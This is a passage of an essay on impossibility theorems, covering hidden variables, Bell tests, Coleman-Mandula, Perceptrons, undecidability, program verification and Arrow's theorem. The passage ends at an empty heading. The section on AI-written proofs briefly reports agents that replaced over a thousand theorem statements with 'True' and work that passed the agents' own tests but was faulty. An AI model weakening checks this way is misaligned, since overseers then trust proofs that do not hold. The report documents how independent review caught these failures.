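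Bell recalled that in 1952 he "saw the impossible done". He could not read von Neumann's book, which was available only in German, and he worked on other subjects for years. In 1966 he published essentially the same objection as Hermann, unaware of her essay. Dardashti points out that two physicists still described the proof in 1963 as an "early and rather decisive answer" to the question of hidden variables.

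Scholars still disagree about whether von Neumann overread his own theorem. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that he did not. When two quantities cannot be measured together, their sum has no obvious meaning, and Bub takes additivity to be von Neumann's definition of that sum, so it cannot be false. On this reading, the theorem shows that in a hidden-variable theory the familiar quantities cannot correspond to operators as they do in quantum mechanics, which is true of Bohm's theory. Dieks defends the same reading and notes that von Neumann promised only to show that hidden variables would require an essential change in the theory.

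Mermin and Schack answer that the premise about sums of operators already defines the sum, so additivity is a further claim that can be false. They add that von Neumann blamed only the premises about operators and never considered dropping additivity, even though doing so would have left quantum mechanics intact. Their account of the argument seems better, because von Neumann concluded that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for hidden variables to exist, whereas Bohm's hidden-variable theory makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Bub and Dieks are right that the theorem excludes a real class of theories, but neither side thinks that it excludes Bohm's.

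Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, suspect that people read too much into von Neumann's theorem partly because of a mistranslation. Von Neumann wrote that he would examine (*prüfen*) the possibility of hidden variables, but the English edition translates the word as "prove". That edition appeared in 1955, so it cannot explain why people overread the theorem before then.

How much the theorem delayed research is also disputed. Mermin wrote in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (1993) that it had deterred generations of graduate students. Two contributors to a debate in *Nature* in 1944 and 1945 did cite it against hidden variables, and de Broglie admitted in 1953 that he had overrated its reach. But de Broglie's theory had already met strong objections at a conference in 1927, five years before the proof appeared. Wolfgang Pauli and Heisenberg rejected Bohm's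 theory, objecting that it treated position differently from momentum, and Pauli called it an "uncashable check" because it predicted nothing new. Neither claimed that von Neumann had ruled it out. The theorem probably put some people off, but a theory without new predictions would have attracted few physicists anyway.

### Bell's theorem and its tests

Bohm's theory is nonlocal, meaning that measuring one particle can instantly affect another far away. Bell asked whether any hidden-variable theory could avoid this. In 1964 he proved that no such theory can if it reproduces all the predictions of quantum mechanics and experimenters can choose their measurements freely.

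*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) presents a version of Bell's theorem in which a source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Alice chooses between two measurements with results $a_0$ and $a_1$, Bob between two with results $b_0$ and $b_1$, and every result is $+1$ or $-1$. The proof has two premises. The first, locality, is that hidden variables $\lambda$ from the particles' common past can influence both results, but neither person's result depends on the other's choice of measurement. The second, freedom of choice, is that the choices are independent of $\lambda$.

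Suppose first that $\lambda$ fixes all four results, and consider

$$a_0b_0+a_0b_1+a_1b_0-a_1b_1=a_0(b_0+b_1)+a_1(b_0-b_1).$$

If $b_0$ and $b_1$ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is $\pm2$. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is $\pm2$. The expression is therefore always $2$ or $-2$, so its average over $\lambda$ cannot exceed 2. The same limit applies if $\lambda$ fixes only the probabilities of the results. Alice and Bob can estimate the four averages in separate runs because their choices do not depend on $\lambda$.

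In quantum mechanics the average can reach $2\sqrt2$, about 2.83, when the particles are suitably entangled, meaning that their joint quantum state cannot be described as one state for each particle. Alice measures spin along two directions at right angles, and Bob measures it along the diagonals between them. Each of the four terms then contributes $1/\sqrt2$.

Bell's premises are much harder to give up than additivity. Some physicists say that his theorem also assumes "realism", meaning that results exist before anyone measures them, and that one could therefore keep locality by denying realism. Laudisa (2013) rejects that reading in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*. The version of the theorem in which $\lambda$ fixes only probabilities supports him, since it does not assume predetermined results.

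Experimenters could also test the limit of 2. Early results exceeded it but left loopholes. Many particles went undetected, so physicists had to assume that those they did detect were a fair sample. In Alain Aspect's 1982 experiments, according to *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (2026), a predictable signal controlled the choice of measurements, so the choices were not truly independent. *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) describes how experimenters closed the detection loophole with ions in 2001 and with photons in 2013, and how several groups closed it together with the locality loophole in 2015. In 2016, about 100,000 volunteers supplied the measurement choices for experiments in twelve laboratories. The 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics recognized this work.

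New tests continue, including *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026), but no experiment can test some of the premises. *Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) points out that experimenters must trust their clocks and rulers, and that they cannot exclude superdeterminism, the idea that causes in the distant past determined both the particles' states and the choices of measurement. Physicists usually reject superdeterminism because it would undermine every other experiment too.

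Theorists have also changed the premises of Bell's theorem. Del Santo and Gisin describe a network of three people in which each pair shares a separate source of particles. Each person always makes the same measurement, yet no local theory with independent sources can reproduce all the quantum predictions. This proof assumes independent sources instead of free choices of measurement. It has its own loophole, because devices that remember earlier rounds and have coordinated slightly in advance can imitate the quantum results.

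Research on entanglement and nonlocality also gave rise to quantum information science, including methods for checking from a cryptographic device's outputs alone that it is using quantum effects. The search for hidden variables thus changed direction. A full counterexample to the common reading of von Neumann's theorem appeared after 20 years, and a widely noticed explanation of its error appeared after 34. Local hidden variables are permanently ruled out unless superdeterminism is true.

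### Coleman and Mandula's theorem and supersymmetry

In the 1960s, particle physicists tried to combine two kinds of symmetry. Space-time symmetries are changes of position, orientation or speed that leave the laws of physics the same. Internal symmetries exchange kinds of particle. The strong nuclear force, for example, hardly changes if protons and neutrons trade places. Internal symmetries sort particles into families. If these symmetries are independent of the space-time symmetries, all members of a family must have the same mass and spin. But a neutron is slightly heavier than a proton, and according to Dardashti's case study, physicists hoped a combined symmetry would account for the difference. They also wanted a single family to include particles with different spins.

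A symmetry called SU(6) achieved the second aim in 1964. It combined a family of eight particles, with two spin states each, and a family of ten, with four each, into one family of 56 states. However, it worked only for particles moving slowly compared with light. Attempts to make it fit relativity failed, and physicists began to prove theorems about why.

William McGlinn proved in 1964 that if the combined symmetry consists of just the internal and space-time symmetries, and rotations and changes of speed do not affect the internal ones, the two sets remain independent. A year later Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh allowed much larger combinations and found that mixing was mathematically possible, but only with physically unreasonable consequences, such as a space-time with more than four dimensions. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula removed further restrictions in 1967 by studying how particles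 scatter off each other. They proved that the internal and space-time symmetries must be independent if five conditions hold. Three of the conditions are that only finitely many kinds of particle lie below any given mass, that particles scatter at almost all energies, and that the scattering varies smoothly with energy and angle.

The argument starts, roughly, from two particles that collide and bounce apart. Conservation of energy and momentum determines everything about their motion except the direction they leave in. A symmetry that mixed with motion in a new way would give rise to another conserved quantity, which would restrict this direction too. Particles could then scatter only at certain angles, which contradicts the condition that scattering varies smoothly.

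Physicists took the theorem as final. Dardashti mentions one published objection, from 1969, which another physicist soon dismissed. Some of the theorem's five conditions had known problems, but nobody tried to avoid its conclusion by weakening them.

The proof also relied on a premise that was not among the five conditions, that symmetries are represented by Lie algebras. A Lie algebra relates two operations $A$ and $B$ by $AB-BA$, the difference between performing them in one order and in the other. In a graded Lie algebra, some pairs are related by the sum $AB+BA$ instead. Mathematicians had introduced these structures in the mid-1950s, more than ten years before the theorem. They make possible supersymmetry, which exchanges particles with whole-number spin and particles with half-integer spin. Two supersymmetry operations can combine into a shift in space-time, so this symmetry does mix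 with motion.

Three groups found supersymmetry while working on other problems. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman published first, in Moscow in 1971. They were trying to explain the way the weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right. Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov wanted to describe the neutrino, and Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino wanted to extend a symmetry of string theory from two dimensions to four. None of their first papers cited Coleman and Mandula. Wess and Zumino noted only later, in a footnote to a second paper, that they had apparently evaded theorems of this kind.

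Physicists stopped searching for mixed symmetries because of the theorem. But the delay lasted only about four years, until Golfand and Likhtman's paper, and more work on ordinary Lie algebras would not have succeeded. The theorem might have been more useful if someone had examined its mathematical assumptions sooner. Rudolf Haag and two colleagues did so in 1975, and proved that supersymmetry is essentially the only addition that graded Lie algebras allow.

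Supersymmetry put particles with different spins into one family, which had been one purpose of combining spacetime and internal symmetries. Combining them through an ordinary Lie algebra remains impossible under Coleman and Mandula's conditions. The other purpose, explaining the difference in mass, disappeared when physicists learned that protons and neutrons are made of quarks, which account for it. Physicists still don't know whether nature is supersymmetric. The Large Hadron Collider found none of the predicted partner particles in its first decade.

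### Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that could learn to recognize patterns. Its basic unit multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Whenever the unit gives a wrong answer, a rule adjusts the weights. If any set of weights gives the right answer for every example, the rule is guaranteed to find such a set after finitely many corrections.

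For some tasks no such weights exist. One is exclusive-or, which requires output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose a unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ could compute it. The four possible inputs give

$$0\le t,\qquad w_1>t,\qquad w_2>t,\qquad w_1+w_2\le t.$$

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1+w_2>2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t$ is at least $t$, so $w_1+w_2>t$, which contradicts the last condition.

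Two layers are enough to compute XOR. One hidden unit outputs 1 if $x_1+x_2>0.5$, meaning at least one input is 1. Another outputs 1 if $x_1+x_2>1.5$, meaning both are. The final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved much more general results about machines in which fixed detectors each take input from part of an image and a single trained unit combines their outputs. One theorem shows that such a machine can compute parity, meaning whether the number of black points in an image is odd, only if at least one detector takes input from every point. Exclusive-or is the two-point case.

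To prove this, suppose each detector looks at no more than $k$ points. Take all the images with $m$ black points and average the weighted total that the final unit receives. The average is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$. To compute parity, the total must be above the threshold for every odd $m$ and not above it for every even $m$. As $m$ runs from 0 to $n$, the polynomial must cross the threshold $n$ times, which requires a degree of at least $n$. So at least one detector must look at all $n$ points.

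These theorems apply only to machines with one trained layer. Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem about networks with several trained layers. They offered instead their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general had no future.

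In a 1996 history of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that this version of events became the official story as symbolic AI established itself and its supporters needed to justify its dominance. Symbolic AI was the rival approach of programming computers with explicit rules and symbols. Neural network research had begun to decline before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to find a good way of training networks with several layers and had moved on to adaptive filters for signals, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to symbolic AI and robots. The US defense research agency ARPA had been funding symbolic AI generously since the early 1960s.

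Hardware also limited neural network research. Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron had 400 light sensors and stored its weights in dials turned by electric motors. Computers of the time were too slow to simulate large networks, but symbolic programs could do more on the same machines.

Minsky and Papert could have contributed to the decline before their book came out, because they had already been presenting their results for several years. Papert later acknowledged that they had wanted to stop money and effort from going into an approach they thought misguided. Still, the lack of a training method would have held the field back even without the book. The most plausible account is that this problem and the competition for funding caused most of the decline, and that the book then gave funders and students a respectable reason to stay away. Researchers outside the main American AI laboratories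 continued to work in the field, including Shun'ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland.

The solution was to replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve. A small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output of a threshold unit, so researchers couldn't tell which weights in the hidden layers to change. A smooth curve let them use calculus to find how each weight affects the error, working backwards from the output through the layers. Paul Werbos described how to apply this method to neural networks in the 1970s. The method, called backpropagation, became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could train hidden units to represent useful features. Computers were also much faster by then.

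Neural-network research changed direction in 1986, 17 years after *Perceptrons*, by dropping the premise of a single trained layer. It also lost Rosenblatt's guarantee that training would find suitable weights whenever they existed, because backpropagation can get stuck even when they do. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether such weights exist can be as hard as 3-SAT, even for a network of three threshold units. No method can therefore always find them in polynomial time unless 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is still an open question.

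## The halting problem (1936), Rice's theorem (1953) and program verification

A computer could always decide in principle whether a small neural network has suitable weights, though it may take impractically long. For many questions about programs, however, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing proved the first such results in 1936, and Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general one in 1953. Researchers nevertheless developed program verification, which means proving that a program does what it should.

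### Two short proofs

A procedure that solves the halting problem would take any program and any input and determine whether the program eventually stops on that input. Suppose such a procedure exists. Then we can write a program $q$ that takes the text of a program $p$ and uses the procedure to check whether $p$ stops when given its own text. If $p$ would stop, $q$ loops forever, and if $p$ would run forever, $q$ stops. When $q$ is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

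The unsolvability of the halting problem also gives a version of Gödel's first theorem. Suppose a formal system proved or disproved every statement of the form "program $p$ stops on input $x$" and was never wrong. A computer could then solve the halting problem by going through the system's proofs until it found one that settled the case.

Turing's paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no procedure can tell whether a machine will keep producing digits, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The second problem is equivalent to the halting problem, and Turing used its undecidability to answer another of Hilbert's questions, whether a mechanical procedure could decide which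 statements of logic are provable. Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

Rice's theorem extends the result to almost everything one might ask about what a program computes. Write $\varphi_e$ for the function that program $e$ computes, which has no value for inputs on which $e$ runs forever. Let $C$ be any set of such functions. The theorem states that an algorithm can decide, for every program $e$, whether

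$$\varphi_e \in C$$

only if $C$ contains all of these functions or none of them.

To prove it, suppose that $C$ contains some but not all of the functions, and that an algorithm decides whether a program's function is in $C$. Assume that the function with no values is outside $C$ (if it is inside, use the functions outside $C$ instead). Pick a program $a$ whose function is in $C$. For any program $p$ and input $x$, write a new program that runs $p$ on $x$, ignores the result, and then does whatever $a$ does. If $p$ stops on $x$, the new program computes the same function as $a$, which is in $C$. If $p$ never stops, the new program never gives a value, so its function is outside $C$. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem.

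Rice's theorem concerns only what a program computes. An algorithm can easily check whether a program's text contains a loop, or whether the program stops within 1,000 steps. Rice's theorem and the halting theorem rule out only a single procedure that answers correctly for every program. They leave open how hard any particular program is to check, which matters for every argument that relies on them, including recent arguments against certifying AI systems.

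The proofs also assume unlimited memory. A computer with $n$ bits of memory and no outside input has only $2^n$ possible states, so if it runs for more than $2^n$ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such a machine, but with even 1,000 bits, running it for $2^{1000}$ steps would take far longer than the age of the universe.

### Automatic checkers

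A program checker is *sound* if it never approves a program that breaks the rule, and *complete* if it approves every program that keeps the rule. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of formal systems.) For a rule such as "never divide by zero", no checker that always finishes can be both. Such a checker would solve the halting problem, because a program that simulates $p$ on $x$ and then divides by zero keeps the rule exactly when $p$ never stops on $x$.

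In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general theory of sound but incomplete checkers, called abstract interpretation. The checker runs through the program with descriptions of possible values in place of the values themselves. In interval analysis, the description of a variable is a lower and an upper limit. The rule for subtraction is

$$[a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

If $x$ lies between 0 and 10, the rule puts $x-x$ between $-10$ and 10, because it ignores that both terms are the same $x$. It then puts $x-x+1$ between $-9$ and 11. This interval contains 0, so the checker warns that dividing by $x-x+1$ could be a division by zero, although the expression always equals 1.

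Loops need a further approximation. If a loop keeps adding 1 to a counter that starts at 0, the analysis finds the intervals $[0,0]$, $[0,1]$, $[0,2]$ and so on, and might never finish. The Cousots solved this with a technique called widening, which jumps to $[0,\infty)$ after a few rounds. Widening guarantees that the analysis finishes but causes more false alarms.

Engineers can remove many false alarms by tailoring the checker to one family of programs. In 2003 Bruno Blanchet, the Cousots and colleagues described how they tailored Astrée to aircraft control software. They added ways to describe how variables relate to each other and how the digital filters in such software behave, which cut the false alarms on a large program from 1,200 to 11. Later that year Astrée checked the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC without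 a false alarm. This proved that the software contained no errors such as division by zero or reading outside an array, but not that it would fly the aircraft correctly. The job was easier because these programs avoid recursion and never request extra memory while running.

Termination provers look for a quantity that shrinks each time a loop repeats but cannot shrink forever. Turing used one in 1949 to prove that a routine for computing factorials always stops. He assigned an ordinal to each stage of the calculation, much as Gentzen had done with proofs, and added that a large whole number would work as well. In 2006 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko presented an automatic prover that could handle more than 20,000 lines of code, and tested it on Windows device drivers. When a tool of this kind finds no suitable quantity, it returns "don't know". This is sometimes unavoidable.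 For example, a program that computes Goodstein's sequences always stops, but a prover limited to Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it does so for every starting number.

Bounded checking gives up soundness instead. To check whether a program can break the rule within, say, 50 steps, the tool translates the question into a formula much like those in 3-SAT. Any solution describes an actual run that breaks the rule, so there are no false alarms as long as the translation is exact. But the tool will miss any error that first occurs after step 50.

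### Proofs written by people

The other option is to give up full automation and let people supply the proof. In 1969 Tony Hoare, building on work by Robert Floyd, published rules for reasoning about programs line by line. For a loop, one needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that each pass through the loop keeps true. Take a program that sets $i$ and $s$ to 0 and then, as long as $i<n$, adds 1 to $i$ and adds the new $i$ to $s$. A suitable invariant is

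$$s=\frac{i(i+1)}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad i\le n.$$

The equation $s=i(i+1)/2$ is true at the start, when both $i$ and $s$ are 0. If it is true before a pass, the new sum is $i(i+1)/2+(i+1)$, which equals $(i+1)(i+2)/2$, so the equation is still true after $i$ increases by 1. The loop ends when $i=n$, so $s$ is then $n(n+1)/2$. A computer can check these steps, but no algorithm can find the proof for every correct program.

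Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into assembly code, is one of the best-known programs with such a proof. The proof guarantees that the assembly code behaves only in ways that the C program permits. According to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the first verified version took about three person-years of work over five years and consisted of 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq).

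CompCert's proof made a measurable difference. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert's wrong-code errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, it was the only compiler in which they could find no more such errors.

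Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took more effort. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. The research group Trustworthy Systems puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including new tools and research, and estimates that a second attempt would take less than 10. By an industry rule of thumb, conventional certification would have cost about $8.7 million and given less assurance.

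Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification started in earnest, and the group later found another 144. Slides by NICTA (2009), the Australian institute behind the project, give a slightly higher count and add about 150 errors in the design and 150 in the specification. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct. According to the seL4 project's website, developers still test the kernel, partly because of such assumptions.

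### The objection of 1979

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had predicted, without relying on undecidability, that verification would not work for real software. Their 1979 article "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that people trust a mathematical theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result, and find mistakes along the way. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They added that the specification of a real system is itself long and complicated, and that programmers keep changing their programs, which makes old proofs useless.

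Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of verification, called the article "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". He thought programmers should develop a program and its proof together, so that both stay simple enough to follow. That works for small algorithms but does not answer the article's objection for an operating system.

Machine checking is a better answer. Since the 1970s, proof assistants such as Robin Milner's LCF have checked every step with a small core program, so a reader who trusts the core does not need to read the proof. Thousands of people can share the work of examining that core, which restores much of the social process that the critics thought was missing. In 2019 a post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, quoted the CompCert result under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

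The objection about specifications still holds when a machine checks the proof, because someone has to read the theorem and decide whether it states what users need. The 150 or so errors in seL4's specification show how easily a specification can be wrong. The objection about changing programs was also correct as long as people had to repair the proofs by hand.

### Proofs written by language models

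Language models are well suited to writing such proofs because a checker rejects every wrong attempt. In the essay *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a researcher who had long avoided verification problems where scale was an obstacle dates the breakthrough to the models of late 2025.

Success rates depend heavily on the task. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. The problems differ between the three languages, and Dafny and Verus leave many proof steps to automatic solvers. On a simpler task, pure verification in Dafny, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

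By July 2026 a model could reprove an entire library of expert-written proofs. Iris is a framework for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, and proving one Iris lemma can take an expert days. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of 4,257 Iris lemmas and gave the statements to Claude Opus 4.7, which proved all of them in about 16 days, 79% at the first attempt. Earlier systems had proved 12% to 48% of easier collections. The original proofs are public and the model may have seen them, but it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean.

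AI systems succeed less often when nobody has found a proof beforehand. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) proved 60% of 280 hard lemmas about C programs and the Linux kernel, up from 47% for the best earlier system. Some of these lemmas may be unprovable. In *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 whole software projects, and the best agent fully completed 27. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of first building reusable lemmas.

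Companies have also applied the method to widely used software. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, describe over three million lines of Lean proof for the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presents proofs for 123 open-source libraries, from a joint project with the company Theorem. These proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

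The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that developers already use to feed random data to a library. An automatic step turns each test into a theorem that the program finishes normally, without a memory error, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude writes a proof and Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. It found hundreds of bugs, including some triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes. Proving each theorem includes proving that one particular program stops, which the undecidability of the halting problem does not rule out.

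Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that these theorems cover only the way each test uses its library. In their made-up example, a library returns stored data in pieces. It should cap each request at the amount of data left, but it caps it at the total amount instead. With 64 bytes stored, a program that asks for 40 bytes twice will read 16 bytes past the end. The test reads only once, so the proof succeeds despite the bug. Lim and colleagues have written broader tests for 29 libraries, which make every permitted sequence of calls, but these are harder to prove. They conclude that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it.

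Agents can also weaken a theorem by accident. Wang and colleagues had agents translate CompCert's proof from Rocq to Lean, which took one expert about six weeks. The first audit found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. Other agents caught this by comparing the translation with the original, and the finished version proves all 4,908 recorded obligations. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) also describes faulty work that passed the agents' own tests but was caught by independent review and testing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) therefore recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code.

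### What held verification back

The effort of writing proofs probably held verification back more than either undecidability or the 1979 article did. Rice's theorem still holds, yet the amount of verified software grew enormously once models could write the proofs. Kan and colleagues likewise blame the work of writing proofs by hand more than any limit of the theory. Undecidability did add to that work, because it rules out an algorithm that finds every proof. But the halting problem is decidable for a computer with finite memory, and this never made verification any easier.

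It is hard to tell how many students or funders the 1979 article discouraged. When it appeared, proof assistants were still primitive and few real programming languages had an exact mathematical definition, so verifying a whole operating system would have been infeasible anyway. Much of the article was itself about the work involved, and it expressed doubt that anyone would write and maintain such long proofs.

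In this report's terms, undecidability redirected the search for a general decision procedure, though there was no software to verify in 1936. In his 1949 proof, Turing already did without a single procedure that handles every program. Users of Astrée accept possible false alarms, and users of CompCert rely on a proof that took years to write. No tool will ever check every program automatically and always be right, however good language models become at finding proofs.

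## Arrow's theorem (1951) and the growth of social choice theory

Kenneth Arrow, an American economist who was still a graduate student, proved that no voting method that combines people's rankings meets a few reasonable conditions for every set of rankings, much as Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. He published the result in a 1950 article and in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Some political scientists concluded that government by the will of the people is impossible. Most economists and philosophers asked which of Arrow's conditions to give up, and their work grew into social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions based on their members' preferences.

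### A voting cycle and five conditions

Suppose three people rank three options from best to worst. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle with no best option, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785.

Arrow asked whether any other method could do better. His theorem applies to two or more people and three or more options, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. In the form now standard, the conditions are:

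- **Unrestricted domain.** The method gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the group ranks $x$ above $y$.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks $x$ against $y$ depends only on how each person ranks $x$ against $y$.
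- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.

No method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting meets all but the second, and with only two options it meets that one too, because a cycle needs at least three options.

The proof concerns groups whose shared preferences always prevail. A group is decisive for $x$ over $y$ if the method ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever all the members prefer $x$ to $y$ and everyone else prefers $y$ to $x$. Suppose the members of such a group rank $x$ first, $y$ second and a third option $z$ last, while everyone else puts $y$ first and orders $x$ and $z$ as they like. The method ranks $x$ above $y$ because the group is decisive, and $y$ above $z$ because everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, so it must rank $x$ above $z$. By independence, this result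 doesn't depend on where anyone places $y$, so the method ranks $x$ above $z$ whenever all the members do, whatever the others prefer. Repeating the argument with the options in other roles shows that the group's shared preference prevails on every pair.

Next, a decisive group with two or more members always contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose the larger group is split into two parts. The first part ranks the options $xyz$, the second $yzx$, and everyone outside the group $zxy$, which is Condorcet's cycle again. The whole group prefers $y$ to $z$, so the method ranks $y$ above $z$. If it also ranks $x$ above $z$, the first part has prevailed against everyone else, so it is decisive. If not, $z$ is at least level with $x$, so $y$ is above $x$, and the second part is decisive for the same reason. By the weak Pareto condition, the group of all voters is decisive. Shrinking it step by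 step leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

### What rankings alone allow

The Scottish economist Duncan Black published a way to avoid the impossibility in 1948, before Arrow published his theorem. Three flatmates, for example, might be choosing whether to heat their flat to 18, 20 or 22 degrees. One wants it as warm as possible, one as cool as possible, and the third ranks 20 first, then 22, then 18. These preferences are single-peaked: the options lie along a line, and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point in either direction. Black proved that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins, here 20 degrees. Condorcet's example isn't single-peaked, because each of its three options is somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences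 the middle option is never anyone's last choice.

This gives up unrestricted domain, so the guarantee no longer holds when people disagree along more than one dimension. Discussion may help by making preferences more single-peaked. In 2013, Christian List and colleagues reported results consistent with this idea, based on comparing rankings before and after organized deliberation.

Weakening the requirement for a group ranking achieves much less. One could require only that strict preferences be transitive, so that A can tie with B and B with C even though C beats A. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every method meeting this weaker requirement and the other conditions creates an oligarchy, a group whose members prevail when they all agree and can each veto any strict group preference that goes against their own. If everyone is an oligarch, the method is fair, but it ranks one option above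 another only when nobody objects. In Condorcet's example, the result is a three-way tie.

Most familiar voting methods violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the Borda count with four candidates, each voter gives four points to their first choice, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), one voter ranks the candidates ABCD and two rank them BACD. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

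That is a drawback, but the independence of irrelevant alternatives is hard to defend as a condition. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected that "irrelevant" has two meanings. In the US presidential election of 2000, it made sense to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. Arrow's condition also requires that the collective ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was a candidate.

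### Using more than rankings

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it meaningless to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even if numbers measure how strongly each person feels, as long as each person has a separate scale. Suppose option $x$ gives two people welfare of 5 and 5, and option $y$ gives them 9 and 3. The totals are 10 and 12, so $y$ seems better. But if the scales are unrelated, dividing the first person's numbers by ten represents that person's preferences equally well. The totals then become 5.5 and 3.9, and $x$ seems better.

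The impossibility disappears once people's welfare can be compared. If welfare levels are comparable, a rule can rank options by how well off the worst-off person is, which favours $x$. If gains and losses are comparable, a rule can add them up, as utilitarians do, which favours $y$. Both rules meet Arrow's conditions in their restated form. But somebody has to make the comparisons and choose between the rules. A government considering a tax may be willing to do this, but it is much harder in an election, where voters could exaggerate.

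Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007 that voters grade the candidates, for example as excellent, good, fair or poor, and that the candidate with the highest median grade win. A candidate's median doesn't depend on the grades given to other candidates, so this method also meets the restated conditions. Arrow accepted late in life that grading falls outside his theorem. But the method can overrule a majority. Suppose one voter grades X excellent and Y good, a second grades X fair and Y poor, and a third grades X poor and Y good. Two of the three think X is better, yet Y wins because its median is good and X's is fair.

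Grades also have to mean the same thing to everyone. Michael Morreau proved in 2016 that if voters' standards can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem much like Arrow's applies. Grading therefore relies on comparisons between people, much as Sen's rules do, though a shared vocabulary may make "good" easier to compare than happiness.

### Lying to a voting rule

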